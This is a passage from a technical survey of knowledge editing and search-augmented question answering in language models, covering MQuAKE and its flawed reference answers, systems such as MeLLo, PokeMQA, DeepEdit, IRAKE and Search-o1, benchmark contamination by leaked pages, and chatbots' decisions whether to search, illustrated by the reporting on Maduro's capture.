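Each reference answer in MQuAKE-CF takes account of only that question's own edits, so it can conflict with other edits when many questions share a store. Suppose one question's edits move the University of Glasgow to Beijing, while the reference answer to another question depends on the university being in Glasgow. A system that correctly applies every stored fact will then be marked wrong on the second question.

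Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeepEdit*, found that edits from other questions made 998 of the 3,000 reference answers in the usual subset incorrect. With all the edits in the store, a perfect system would have scored about 67%. They removed the affected questions to make a cleaner set, MQuAKE-2002, and built a harder one, MQuAKE-hard, with 429 questions that each depend on four edits.

Zhong and colleagues corrected their subset in September 2024. The scores above come from the corrected version, so the error doesn't explain why MeLLo got worse as the store grew, but it does affect earlier comparisons, including those in *PokeMQA*.

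Scoring rules also differ between papers. *PokeMQA* gives credit for a correct answer to any of the three versions of a question, while *DeepEdit* uses only the first. With GPT-3.5 and the full store on the old subset, MeLLo scored 35.3% in *PokeMQA* and 20.0% in *DeepEdit*, and the difference in scoring probably accounts for much of that gap.

Even with correct reference answers, the test has become less realistic. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, point out that newer models' training data already includes the changes of 2021 to 2023. Some of those changes are now outdated. For example, Sunak is no longer prime minister. The invented edits avoid this but can clash with related facts. One moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, which makes it unclear who could win the European football championship.

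### PokeMQA: checking the intermediate answers

A model can reach a correct final answer through wrong steps. Gu and colleagues give the example of a question about which continent Lionel Messi's football club is in. A model can name the right continent while relying on one outdated fact and one that was never true.

Gu and colleagues therefore introduced hop-wise accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if every intermediate answer is also correct. With Llama 2 7B and one real change in the store at a time, MeLLo gave the right final answer to 97.7% of questions but got every step right in only 0.21%. They found that the model was mostly taking shortcuts instead of following the steps in the prompt. Shortcuts would have been easy because the store held only one fact, which every search returned.

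Hop-wise accuracy is strict, because it also counts a sound chain as wrong if it reaches the answer by a different route. But the size of the gap shows that the 97.7% was largely meaningless as a measure of reasoning.

MeLLo uses one prompt to make the model split a question into simple ones, answer them and detect contradictions. Gu and colleagues thought this was too much for one prompt, so their system, PokeMQA, uses two small trained classifiers to detect contradictions. The first discards stored facts that are clearly unrelated to a simple question, and the second picks the best match from the rest. If a fact matches, the main model answers from it. Otherwise, it uses what it learned in training. The main model stays frozen, and the classifiers don't need retraining for each new fact.

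With GPT-3.5 and all the real changes in the store, PokeMQA got 78.2% of final answers right, compared with 74.6% for MeLLo. The gap widened to 67.9% against 53.5% when every step had to be right. On the invented edits, PokeMQA scored 39.8% on this stricter measure and MeLLo 25.3%, though the faulty reference answers lowered both scores.

### Edit skipping

A system can also fail when its question doesn't match the way the store records the fact. *DeepEdit* gives an example with two edited facts, that George Orwell died in Bucharest and that Bucharest is in North America. The test question asks for the continent where the writer of *1984* died. MeLLo correctly identified Orwell and then generated the question "In which continent did George Orwell die?" The model's tentative answer was Europe. The search returned the fact that Orwell died in Bucharest, which doesn't contradict that answer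 if the model still places Bucharest in Europe. MeLLo never generated a question about where Bucharest was, so it never retrieved the edit that places the city in North America.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, call this edit skipping. It happens when a simple question is broader or narrower than the stored fact. "Who is the First Lady of the United States?" is too broad to match a fact about who is president. "Which state is Los Angeles located in?" is too narrow to match an invented fact that Los Angeles is in Asia.

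The same problem arises with the question about the prime minister's spouse. If the model treats it as one simple question, it may answer "Victoria Starmer". The closest stored fact might then be that Andy Burnham is prime minister. That fact doesn't mention Victoria Starmer, so the model could easily keep its old answer.

DeepEdit reduces the problem by treating stored facts as possible next steps in the reasoning. The model writes a step, and the system retrieves the facts closest to it. The same model then checks that each candidate follows from the previous step, is relevant to the question, and does not repeat an earlier step or conflict with the new facts. Among the candidates that pass, the system prefers a stored fact to the model's own sentence. In the Orwell example, this led from his death in Bucharest to the fact that Bucharest is in North America.

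With GPT-3.5 and a full store, DeepEdit scored 53.7% on MQuAKE-2002 and MeLLo scored 25.1%. On MQuAKE-hard, they scored 48.0% and 1.6%. With Llama 2 7B, which was worse at checking the rules, their scores on MQuAKE-2002 were almost the same, at 12.9% and 11.8%.

Liu and colleagues' system, IRAKE, searches the store before splitting the question. It takes the three closest facts and has the model choose the most useful. It then shows the model the question that this fact answers, such as "Which continent is Los Angeles located in?", so that the model's next question will match the store. It withholds the fact itself at this point because a surprising fact could disrupt the model's reasoning. IRAKE also uses solved examples of similar questions. If the guided attempt finds no edit, it goes back and tries without guidance.

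With Llama 3 8B and all the edits for MQuAKE-2002 in the store, the results were:

| System | Final answer right (%) | Every step right (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 14.3 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| DeepEdit | 17.8 | 9.5 | 18.1 |
| PokeMQA | 36.8 | 25.0 | 5.4 |
| IRAKE | 55.2 | 44.8 | 14.6 |

Without guidance from stored facts, IRAKE's score fell to 42.1%, so matching the questions to the store helped. DeepEdit did much worse here than in its original test. It also scored only 20.5% with GPT-4o mini, a newer model than GPT-3.5, so its large lead over MeLLo may depend on the model and prompts.

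### Half a million changes to Wikidata

A few thousand edits is a small store. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a much larger test built from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. It has 506,035 questions and answers in eight batches, and the models tested could not answer about 82% of the questions before any editing. Some of the changes add old facts, such as the name of the medieval scholar Omar Khayyám's teacher, rather than reflecting recent events.

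Thede and colleagues updated five models with 7 to 8 billion weights and compared three approaches, of which weight editing did worst. With Llama 2 7B, the accuracy of ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE is designed for long series of edits and keeps changed copies of some weights beside the originals. Its accuracy did not collapse, but within 10,000 edits it was no better than the unedited model's.

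Retrieval did best. The system stored each question with its answer and gave the model the two pairs closest to the new question. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the test repeated a stored question, and it was still 78.6% when the question was reworded and 66.2% when it was written in the voice of a character such as a pirate. Retrieval at most doubled the time needed to answer. However, accuracy on older reworded questions declined as newer facts filled the store.

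On multi-hop questions, however, retrieval barely improved on the original model. For example, one pair of facts was that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. A question that joins them doesn't mention the iPod, so a search for the whole question is unlikely to find the second fact. The system found both facts for only 10% of such questions. Even when it found both, the models did only about as well as with the first fact alone.

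This system searched once and didn't split the question, so its result doesn't show how well MeLLo or IRAKE would do. Splitting should help with the missing "iPod", but the two methods' scores on a few thousand edits may not hold with half a million.

The third approach was further training with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. It beat the specialised editing methods at this scale without slowing the model's answers. Its accuracy declined as the batches accumulated, eventually falling to or below the original model's. Blending the added weights from each batch with the earlier ones largely prevented this, and after about 100,000 edits the blended version was more accurate. It was the best option when slower answers were unacceptable, but it was still much less accurate than retrieval.

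### The case for changing the weights

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) also found that retrieval works better than weight editing. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, they varied the number of edits and the complexity of the facts, and tested mathematical reasoning. A simple retrieval system beat every weight-editing method in every condition, and the edits consistently damaged the models' other abilities.

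Their explanation starts from the lists of numbers that a model uses internally to represent text. These vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. The relative effect of an edit in direction k is

R = √n × |c| / σ

where n is the number of texts sampled, c is the size of the edit's effect in that direction and σ measures how much the representations normally vary there. When σ is tiny, even a small edit is large by comparison. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest σ is about 128 million times the smallest. The formula doesn't show that these fragile directions matter for the model's answers, so the case against weight editing rests mainly on the measured damage.

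The strongest argument for weight editing is that it doesn't lengthen the prompt or slow the answer, and better methods can now carry an edit through several steps of reasoning. *ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) edits both the layers that hold a fact and the earlier layers that help bring it into use. On questions from MQuAKE, ACE scored 58.2% with Qwen3-8B, while ROME scored 28.8% and MEMIT 18.7%. But these questions were easier, because they were limited to those the unedited model could reliably answer. MEMIT scored 38.6% on them with GPT-J, compared with 11.8% in Zhong and colleagues' test, so the ACE result can't be compared directly with MeLLo's.

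Another method, *EngramEdit* (2026), puts new facts in a separate part of the model by changing entries in a memory that short sequences of words activate. The edited facts remained accessible after 5,000 successive edits, and the model could use them in chains of up to four steps. Like the other methods in this group, *EngramEdit* requires access to the model's internals.

A system like MeLLo needs several searches and a longer prompt for each question, and someone has to keep the store current. Anyone who can write to the store can also plant false facts in it, as Gu and colleagues warn. But a bad fact is easy to remove from the store, and the method works with a closed model.

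Further training may have an advantage when a model doesn't use what it retrieves. Zheng and colleagues tested this with fictional events set between 2030 and 2035, such as elections and typhoons, which no model could have seen and which don't contradict established facts. With Llama 3.1 8B, MeLLo, PokeMQA and DeepEdit averaged only 17.1%. The model declined to answer 72.5% of the time, even when it had the relevant facts. This may be partly because the model is small, or because the questions were about a future that it could reasonably treat as unknowable.

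Their alternative, Synapse, trains the model on invented news reports of the events, and then on pairs of good and bad answers that discourage outdated replies and needless refusals. It beat earlier methods by about 14 points. A larger model has to write the training material, and someone has to repeat the training as new events occur.

Training and retrieval can also work together. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) trains a model once to reason with edited facts and then retrieves new ones as needed, so when a fact changes, only the store has to be updated. In Zheng and colleagues' test, which inserted 542 facts, a model trained with Synapse that also received ten retrieved facts had the highest accuracy on every type of question.

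## Search-o1: retrieving in the middle of reasoning

MeLLo alternates reasoning with lookups, but it can only search a small store of corrected facts. *Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a frozen model search the web. It uses a reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, and the model can pause anywhere in that chain to search.

### Why one search is not enough

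On a multi-hop question, the second query often depends on the answer to the first. To answer a question about the prime minister's wife, for example, a system must first find out that Andy Burnham is prime minister and then search for his wife.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a single search misses, using 830 very hard questions with human-checked evidence documents. When the whole question served as the query, the first five results from BM25 contained 1.2% of the evidence documents, and those from the best embedding model contained 14.5%. That model's first 1,000 results contained only 76.7%. GPT-5 used the same embedding model but wrote its own queries, about 22 per question with five results each, and found 79.0% of the evidence in at most about 110 results.

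Search-o1 builds on three earlier methods that search repeatedly:

- ReAct (Yao and colleagues, 2022) prompts a model to write a thought, take an action such as a Wikipedia search, read the result and repeat. With PaLM it scored 27.4% on HotpotQA, slightly less than the 29.4% of a plain chain of thought. The 35.1% that Zhao and colleagues compared with Verify-and-Edit came from combining ReAct with self-consistency.
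- IRCoT (Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) uses each new sentence of the chain of thought as the next query. With GPT-3, it improved answers on four multi-hop tests by up to 15 points over a single search.
- FLARE (Jiang and colleagues, 2023) has the model draft its next sentence, and searches only if the draft contains a token with low probability. On 2WikiMultihopQA it scored 51.0%, compared with 39.4% for a single search. It needs token probabilities, which many closed models don't expose.

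### How Search-o1 works

Li and colleagues used QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model with 32 billion weights. On hard science questions, its reasoning contained the word "perhaps" more than 30 times per question on average, which they took as a sign that it often lacked a fact it needed. Search-o1 lets it look such facts up:

1. The prompt explains that the model can search by writing a query between two special markers, up to a set number of times.
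2. The model starts reasoning. When it closes a query, the software pauses it, sends the query to Bing and fetches the top ten pages.
3. In a separate call, the same model receives the pages, the query and the reasoning so far. It analyses the pages and then writes a short passage of useful information, or reports that it found none.
4. The software inserts only this short passage into the original chain, and the model resumes from there.
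5. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer. If it never does, the system uses the answer the model gave without searching.

Li and colleagues call step 3 Reason-in-Documents. Without it, long and mostly irrelevant pages would be inserted in the middle of the model's reasoning and could disrupt it. They also suspected that training focused on reasoning had made these models worse at understanding long documents. The separate call keeps the pages and their analysis out of the main reasoning chain.

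The drawback is that the main chain never contains the pages themselves. If the condensed passage is wrong, the model can check it only against its stored knowledge and further searches.

### One question through the loop

In one test question, trans-cinnamaldehyde, the compound that gives cinnamon its flavour, goes through three reactions. The model has to work out how many carbon atoms the final product has.

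The model began with the first reaction, which uses a type of compound called a Grignard reagent. It wrote that the reagent should turn the aldehyde into an alcohol, then searched for "reaction of grignard reagent with aldehyde" to check this. The condensed passage correctly stated that this reaction adds one carbon atom, which takes the count from nine to ten.

The passage then added that the later reactions would not change the number of carbon atoms, so the final product should also have ten. This was wrong, and it probably didn't come from the web pages, because the query was only about the first reaction. The separate call had access to the whole problem through the earlier reasoning, and the claim seems to be a guess about the later reactions.

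Back in the main chain, the model accepted ten carbon atoms for the first product and worked out the rest itself. The second reaction adds none and the third adds one, so the model correctly answered 11. Ten was also an option, so a model that relied more on the passage would have got the question wrong.

A simpler question was whether the bands Goo Goo Dolls and Echosmith formed in the same city. The first search gave Buffalo for Goo Goo Dolls. The next gave Chino, California, for Echosmith, but when the model double-checked, it got Toluca Lake in Los Angeles. Another search showed that Chino is the band's home town and Toluca Lake is where it formed. The model then looked for a connection between Echosmith and Buffalo until it reached its search limit, and correctly answered no. The repeated searches exposed an error, but either place in California would have led to the same answer.

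An early error does more damage when later queries depend on it. Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation by Evidence Retroactivity in LLMs*, give the example of a question that depends on which manager recruited David Beckham. A search for who recruited him led to Manchester United's youth coach, Eric Harrison, instead of its manager, Alex Ferguson, so the remaining steps were about the wrong man. Their system rescores all its evidence after each search, so it can drop Harrison later. Search-o1 has no such step and relies on the model to detect the mistake.

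### What repeated search and condensing each added

Li and colleagues compared Search-o1 with three other ways of using the same model. In the first, the model answered without searching. In the second, it received ten documents from one search for the original question. In the third, it could search repeatedly, but the results went into its chain of reasoning uncondensed. The table shows exact-match scores for the four multi-hop tests and the percentage of correct answers for the other two tests.

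| Test | No search | One search | Repeated search, not condensed | Search-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.4 | 34.2 | 43.0 | 45.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 34.4 | 35.6 | 58.4 | 58.0 |
| MuSiQue (two to four steps) | 9.0 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 16.6 |
| Bamboogle (questions Google got wrong) | 38.4 | 55.2 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 58.1 | 58.6 | 61.6 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 33.0 | 24.1 | 26.8 | 33.0 |

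The average score on the four multi-hop tests rose from 33.9% with one search to 41.8% with repeated search and 44.0% with condensing, so most of the improvement came from searching again. The gain from repeated search was largest on 2WikiMultihopQA, where one search added about 1 point and repeated search added 24. On two sets of single-fact questions, repeated search was on average no better than one search.

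Long reasoning made little difference for these lookups. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, averaged 41.9% on the multi-hop tests with repeated search, the same as QwQ. On the science questions, though, it scored 47.0%, far below QwQ's 61.6%.

Those questions come from GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists wrote them to be "Google-proof", and skilled people from other fields got only about a third right despite having web access and spending half an hour per question. Search-o1 answered 126 of the 198 questions in the Diamond set correctly, 11 more than the model without search, and seven of those 11 were in chemistry. On a larger set of 546 questions, it scored 57.9%, compared with 51.8% without search. That was higher than the overall scores of physicists, chemists and biologists, but mainly because each group had to answer questions outside its own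 field. On chemistry questions, the chemists got 72.6% and Search-o1 got 40.7%.

The evidence for condensing is weaker. It raised the number of correct answers on GPQA Diamond by four. Even if it corrected four answers and spoiled none, chance alone would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, one time in eight. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of condensing, because the version without it showed the model ten short snippets first and let it choose which pages to open.

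Condensing the retrieved documents made the clearest difference in programming. Repeated search without condensing lowered the number of solved problems from 37 to 30 out of 112, and adding condensing brought it back to 37. This fits the idea that condensing keeps irrelevant text from disrupting the model's reasoning.

Newer search loops also condense the reasoning chain itself. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) describes a loop in which the model can search, answer or write a summary at each step. The summary replaces everything before it, so models with limited context windows can keep searching.

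GPQA is no longer very useful for measuring how much search helps a model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 94% on the Diamond set and that Anthropic considers the test saturated.

### Fixed collections and the live web

Researchers now mostly test search on questions whose answers are far harder to find. One such test is BrowseComp, which Zeng and colleagues used for their verifier. OpenAI released its 1,266 questions in 2025, and systems normally answer them using the live web. This is realistic, but the web and search engines keep changing, so nobody can repeat a test exactly. It is also unclear whether a high score comes from a good model or a good search engine.

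BrowseComp-Plus removes this uncertainty by giving every system the same 100,195 documents. Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 look for pages that supported each known answer, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking them. To add misleading pages, the researchers split each question into about seven simpler ones and collected the Google results for those. An average question has 6 documents with evidence and 76 misleading ones.

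With a fixed collection, researchers can change only the search tool. Replacing BM25 with the best embedding model raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 14.3% to 36.8%. On the live web, a gap like that between two products could easily be mistaken for a difference between their models. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents directly, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to find the evidence with the better search tool.

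A collection built around the questions is easier to search than the web. When Chen and colleagues added nearly 10 million other documents, the open model Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. Newer tests use much larger collections. *CORE* (2026) includes a collection of 553 million documents and keeps only the questions answerable from them.

A fixed collection also can't test whether a system finds the latest facts. Another test in *CORE* uses a copy of Wikipedia from 1 November 2023, when Rishi Sunak was prime minister. On that evidence, the right answer to our question would be Akshata Murty.

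### Leaked pages

A system that searches the live web may find the test it is taking, because many benchmarks are public and copies of their questions and answers circulate on data-sharing sites, exam-preparation sites and forums. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished three degrees of leakage: search results that point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. They checked for all three as Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, answered medical questions.

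The worst case was MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The agent found a leaked answer for 507 of the 2,089 questions (24%) and got about 95% of those right. Its current answer was correct 19% of the time before it opened the leaked page, counting no answer yet as wrong, and 79% of the time one step later. Pages that contained the question without the answer didn't consistently help.

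Web search raised the agent's overall score on MedMCQA from 72.5% to 87.3%. If the agent had scored 72.5% on the 507 leaked questions, as it did on the whole set without search, its overall score would have been about 82%. Leaks may therefore explain about a third of the apparent benefit of search, assuming those questions were of average difficulty.

Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4 points on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. I think this figure is too high. They compared the score on all 149 questions with the score on those for which no suspicious search result appeared, and the two groups may differ in difficulty. The agent found a leaked answer for only three of the questions, which could add at most 2 points.

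Frequent leaks don't always change the score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without it.

### Answers the model already has

Keeping leaked pages out doesn't help if the model already has the answer in its weights. Its training data may have included the test, or enough about the subject to answer the question. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested for this by taking away the search tools. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, although the questions are supposed to require long searches.

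A second experiment used BrowseComp-Plus with all the supporting documents removed, so that searches could only return irrelevant or misleading pages. Across six models, the average score fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it. The paper treats the drop as a failure, because a robust model should keep a plausible answer when it finds nothing better. But the score doesn't distinguish between a model that switched to a wrong answer and one that declined to give an unsupported one. Declining may be better for someone who needs reliable facts.

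The queries also suggest that the models often use search to confirm a guess. More than half of the queries contained a key idea that first appeared in the model's own reasoning instead of in a search result. RARR ran the same risk when it searched for claims from its own draft. When a search returned supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

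The paper introduces a set of 335 new questions, also called LiveBrowseComp, to measure how well models search without help from stored knowledge. Each question depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the set was built. One asks about a software flaw disclosed in 2026. People solved 31% of the new questions, about the same as the 30% they solved on BrowseComp. All 11 models tested scored lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp, by 14 to 36 points. Their ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 scored lowest of the 11 on BrowseComp but beat five of the others on the new questions.

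### 2026 models with and without search

How much search adds depends heavily on the test. The Humanity's Last Exam scores below come from R&D World (2026) for GPT-5.5 and from Vellum, a software company, for the two Claude models. "Tools" on that test usually include running code as well as searching. In the BrowseComp rows, a question counts as correct if any of four attempts was right, so these scores are higher than single-attempt scores.

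| Test | Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 |
| BrowseComp | MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 73.0 |
| BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4 | 69.8 |
| LiveBrowseComp | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | below 2 | 41.4 |
| LiveBrowseComp | GPT-5.4 | below 2 | 43.2 |

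On Humanity's Last Exam, the models that did better without tools gained less from them. That exam mostly tests established knowledge and reasoning, so the result doesn't show that better models need search less. Models depend almost entirely on search for facts newer than their training data, and LiveBrowseComp is the closest of these tests to the problem of correcting outdated knowledge. Scores there were below 50%, although the models tested are no longer the newest. On ordinary BrowseComp, where stored knowledge helps, R&D World lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team of agents.

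### Given a search tool, or trained to use one

Search-o1 relies on prompting to make a model search, whereas Search-R1 (Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to search, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. This changes the weights, but only to teach the model when and how to search, not to insert particular facts. With Qwen2.5-7B, Search-R1 averaged 43% exact match on seven question sets, compared with 21% for Search-o1's prompting on the same model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Search-o1, which was designed for a larger reasoning model, but prompting clearly left much of the small model's potential unused.

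On harder questions, this kind of training has helped much less. *CAFE* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on BrowseComp-Plus, where it scored 4.4% exact match before training, 6.8% after training on examples and then by reinforcement, and 7.7% with an improved form of feedback. In Chen and colleagues' test, a 32-billion-weight version of Search-R1 scored 10.4% with the best search tool. Qwen3-32B, which had only been given the tool and told to use it, got the same score. (Search-R1 was built on an older Qwen model, which may hide some of the benefit of its training.)

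Both models stopped searching early. Search-R1 averaged 1.7 searches per question, while GPT-5 averaged about 22. Results from gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model optimised for using search tools, show how much continued searching can matter. It scored 13.4% with 1.9 searches per question at its low reasoning setting and 34.6% with 23.9 at its high setting, although it also reasoned for longer at the high setting.

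When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B all the right documents, it answered 83.3% of the questions correctly, so reading the evidence was not the main difficulty. When it had to find the documents itself, it averaged only 0.94 searches per question, which means it answered some questions without searching.

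## Deciding whether to search: chatbots and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

Commercial chatbots can also fail to search when they need to, as two did publicly on 3 January 2026. Early that day, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York, according to The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026).

### Four chatbots, one question

Hours later, Brian Barrett, executive editor of WIRED, put the same question about the capture to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity said the question's premise was "not supported by credible reporting" and that Maduro was still president as of late 2025. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake. They must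 have relied on search results, because the event was only hours old and could not have been in their training data.

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because of the models' knowledge cutoffs. The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (CJR, 27 January 2026). When its researchers gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center inferred that the problem was the decision whether to search.

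The knowledge cutoff explains why ChatGPT needed to search, but not why it didn't. The correct answers from Claude and Gemini on the same day support the Tow Center's view. The Tow Center's own retest is weaker evidence, because something may have changed in between. When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after the first reports, the problem was gone, and he assumed that OpenAI had patched it. Alternatively, ChatGPT may search on some attempts and not on others. Either way, correcting the answer didn't require new weights.

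Perplexity's error may have had a different cause. A spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system therefore spent less computation on it, and the answer may have come from outdated data. Searching takes time and money, so chatbots don't do it for every question. Automated routing selects tools for each question based on signals from the prompt and its context, and companies don't disclose how this works.

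Sometimes the user decides whether to search. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) compared the companies' help pages in September. ChatGPT searches automatically when a question is about something current, while Claude's users switch search on for each conversation. Google doesn't disclose when Gemini searches.

### Why a model can't easily tell that it is out of date

A model has to judge from its stored knowledge whether that knowledge is out of date, but its training data lacks the text that would reveal a change. For a model with a cutoff of September 2024, a question about Maduro's capture resembles "How many eggs do tigers lay?", an example from *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026). Both questions contradict the model's stored knowledge. The model should reject the premise of the tiger question but search for evidence on the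 Maduro question.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models, with and without built-in search, on facts from news published on 17 and 18 November 2025 and on widely known facts about related themes. Whether a model searched depended partly on the wording of the question, so a model may search because a question sounds like news rather than because it has detected a gap in its knowledge.

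Barrett's question mentioned the event, but a question like "Who is married to the British prime minister?" gives no hint that anything has changed. *BlindToChange* (2026) tests agents on requests of this kind, where the unmentioned change is a death or a senator leaving office. The system prompt gave each model its knowledge cutoff and told it to search for anything that might have changed since. Agents still failed, in some cases after searching for something unrelated. Other searches could have revealed the change only indirectly. For example, a current list of Senate Judiciary Committee members would omit a senator who had left office, but the agent would have to notice the missing name.

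### PopQA and the popularity rule

One way around the problem is to have a separate program, rather than the model, decide whether to search. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) based this decision on how well known the subject of a question is. They expected models to store facts that many web pages discuss and to miss the rest. If they were right, the program could decide from the question alone.

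To test this, they built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. They sampled Wikidata triples with 16 kinds of relation, such as author, director and country, and turned each into a question with a template. They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) answered about 35% of the questions correctly from stored knowledge, and it was more accurate on questions about more popular subjects. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mostly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion weights scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16% and GPT-3 scored 19%.

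Mallen and colleagues then added the top paragraph from a Wikipedia search to each prompt. With an embedding retriever called Contriever, the effect on GPT-3 was:

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without it | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and spoiled 10%, for a net gain of 7 points. The two groups differed mainly in the quality of the retrieved paragraph, which contained a correct answer in 88% of the cases that retrieval corrected but in only 14% of those it spoiled. A system that searched only when searching helped would get 51% right (the 24% that were right either way, plus the 17% corrected and the 10% spoiled), compared with 41% for always searching.

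The popularity rule is an attempt to get some of those ten points:

retrieve if views(subject) < threshold(relation)

Mallen and colleagues chose the threshold for each relation that gave the highest accuracy on a separate set of questions. GPT-3 already handles popular subjects well, so skipping retrieval for them avoids many of the answers that retrieved text would have spoiled. The best version, which had GPT-3 write its own background passage before answering questions about popular subjects, scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best system without the rule. With BM25 as the retriever, GPT-3 needed a search for only 40% of questions. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights gained much less because they stored so few facts that the rule had them search almost every time.

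Popularity predicts whether a model has stored a fact, but not whether the fact is still true. Venezuela and the United Kingdom are among the best-known subjects on Wikipedia, so the rule would tend to skip the search for who leads them. Breaking news makes this worse, because more page views make a search less likely under the rule, and Maduro's capture must have sent many readers to his Wikipedia page. PopQA could hardly have exposed this weakness, because facts such as who wrote a book don't change, and the retrieved text came from a Wikipedia copy of December 2018.

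Having a separate threshold for each relation could help a little. If the tuning questions had up-to-date answers, the threshold for "head of government" might rise until the system always searched for that relation. But then the decision to search would depend only on the relation, not on popularity.

### Triggers based on uncertainty

Most newer methods that need no training search when the model seems unsure. Verify-and-Edit does this by comparing complete answers. TARG, by Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, needs only the first 20 tokens of a draft. At each token it measures the gap g between the scores of the model's first and second choices, and then averages over the k = 20 tokens:

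U = (1/k) Σ exp(−g / 3)

A gap of 6 contributes 0.14 and a gap of 0.3 contributes 0.90, so U is high when the model's top two tokens often have close scores. If U exceeds a threshold, the system retrieves five passages and the model answers with them in the prompt. Otherwise, the model answers from stored knowledge. The operator can set the threshold to fit a budget, for example to search for only one question in ten. For closed models, another version of TARG compares five short random drafts and needs only their text.

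*L-RAG* (2026) also uses uncertainty, but first gives the model a summary of the documents, so it has some outside context even when it doesn't retrieve more. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) avoids trained classifiers because a classifier that predicts what one model knows may not work for another. The exact measure of uncertainty may not matter much. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared 27 standard measures with eight methods designed for deciding when to retrieve, and the standard measures gave comparable accuracy with less computation.

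Asking the model whether it needed to search worked poorly in Wang and colleagues' test. When Llama 3.1 8B decided for itself, it searched for 32% of the questions from Natural Questions and got 46.4% right. It scored 53.8% when it never searched and 48.6% when it always did.

Like Verify-and-Edit's agreement rule, these triggers can miss outdated facts. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal representations of six models from four families. The direction that indicated whether a fact had changed since training was nearly perpendicular to the directions for correctness and uncertainty, so a measure of uncertainty carries almost no information about whether a fact is outdated. A separate classifier could use the first direction to detect outdated facts, but it would need access to the model's internals and examples of facts that have changed.

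### Whether the answer can change

A program can also judge from the question whether the answer is likely to change. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected 4,757 questions in seven languages, which linguists labelled as stable or changeable. They trained a small classifier on these labels without changing the language model. The classifier scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.81 when they asked it whether the answer would change. The language models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with the labels (0.17 to 0.35).

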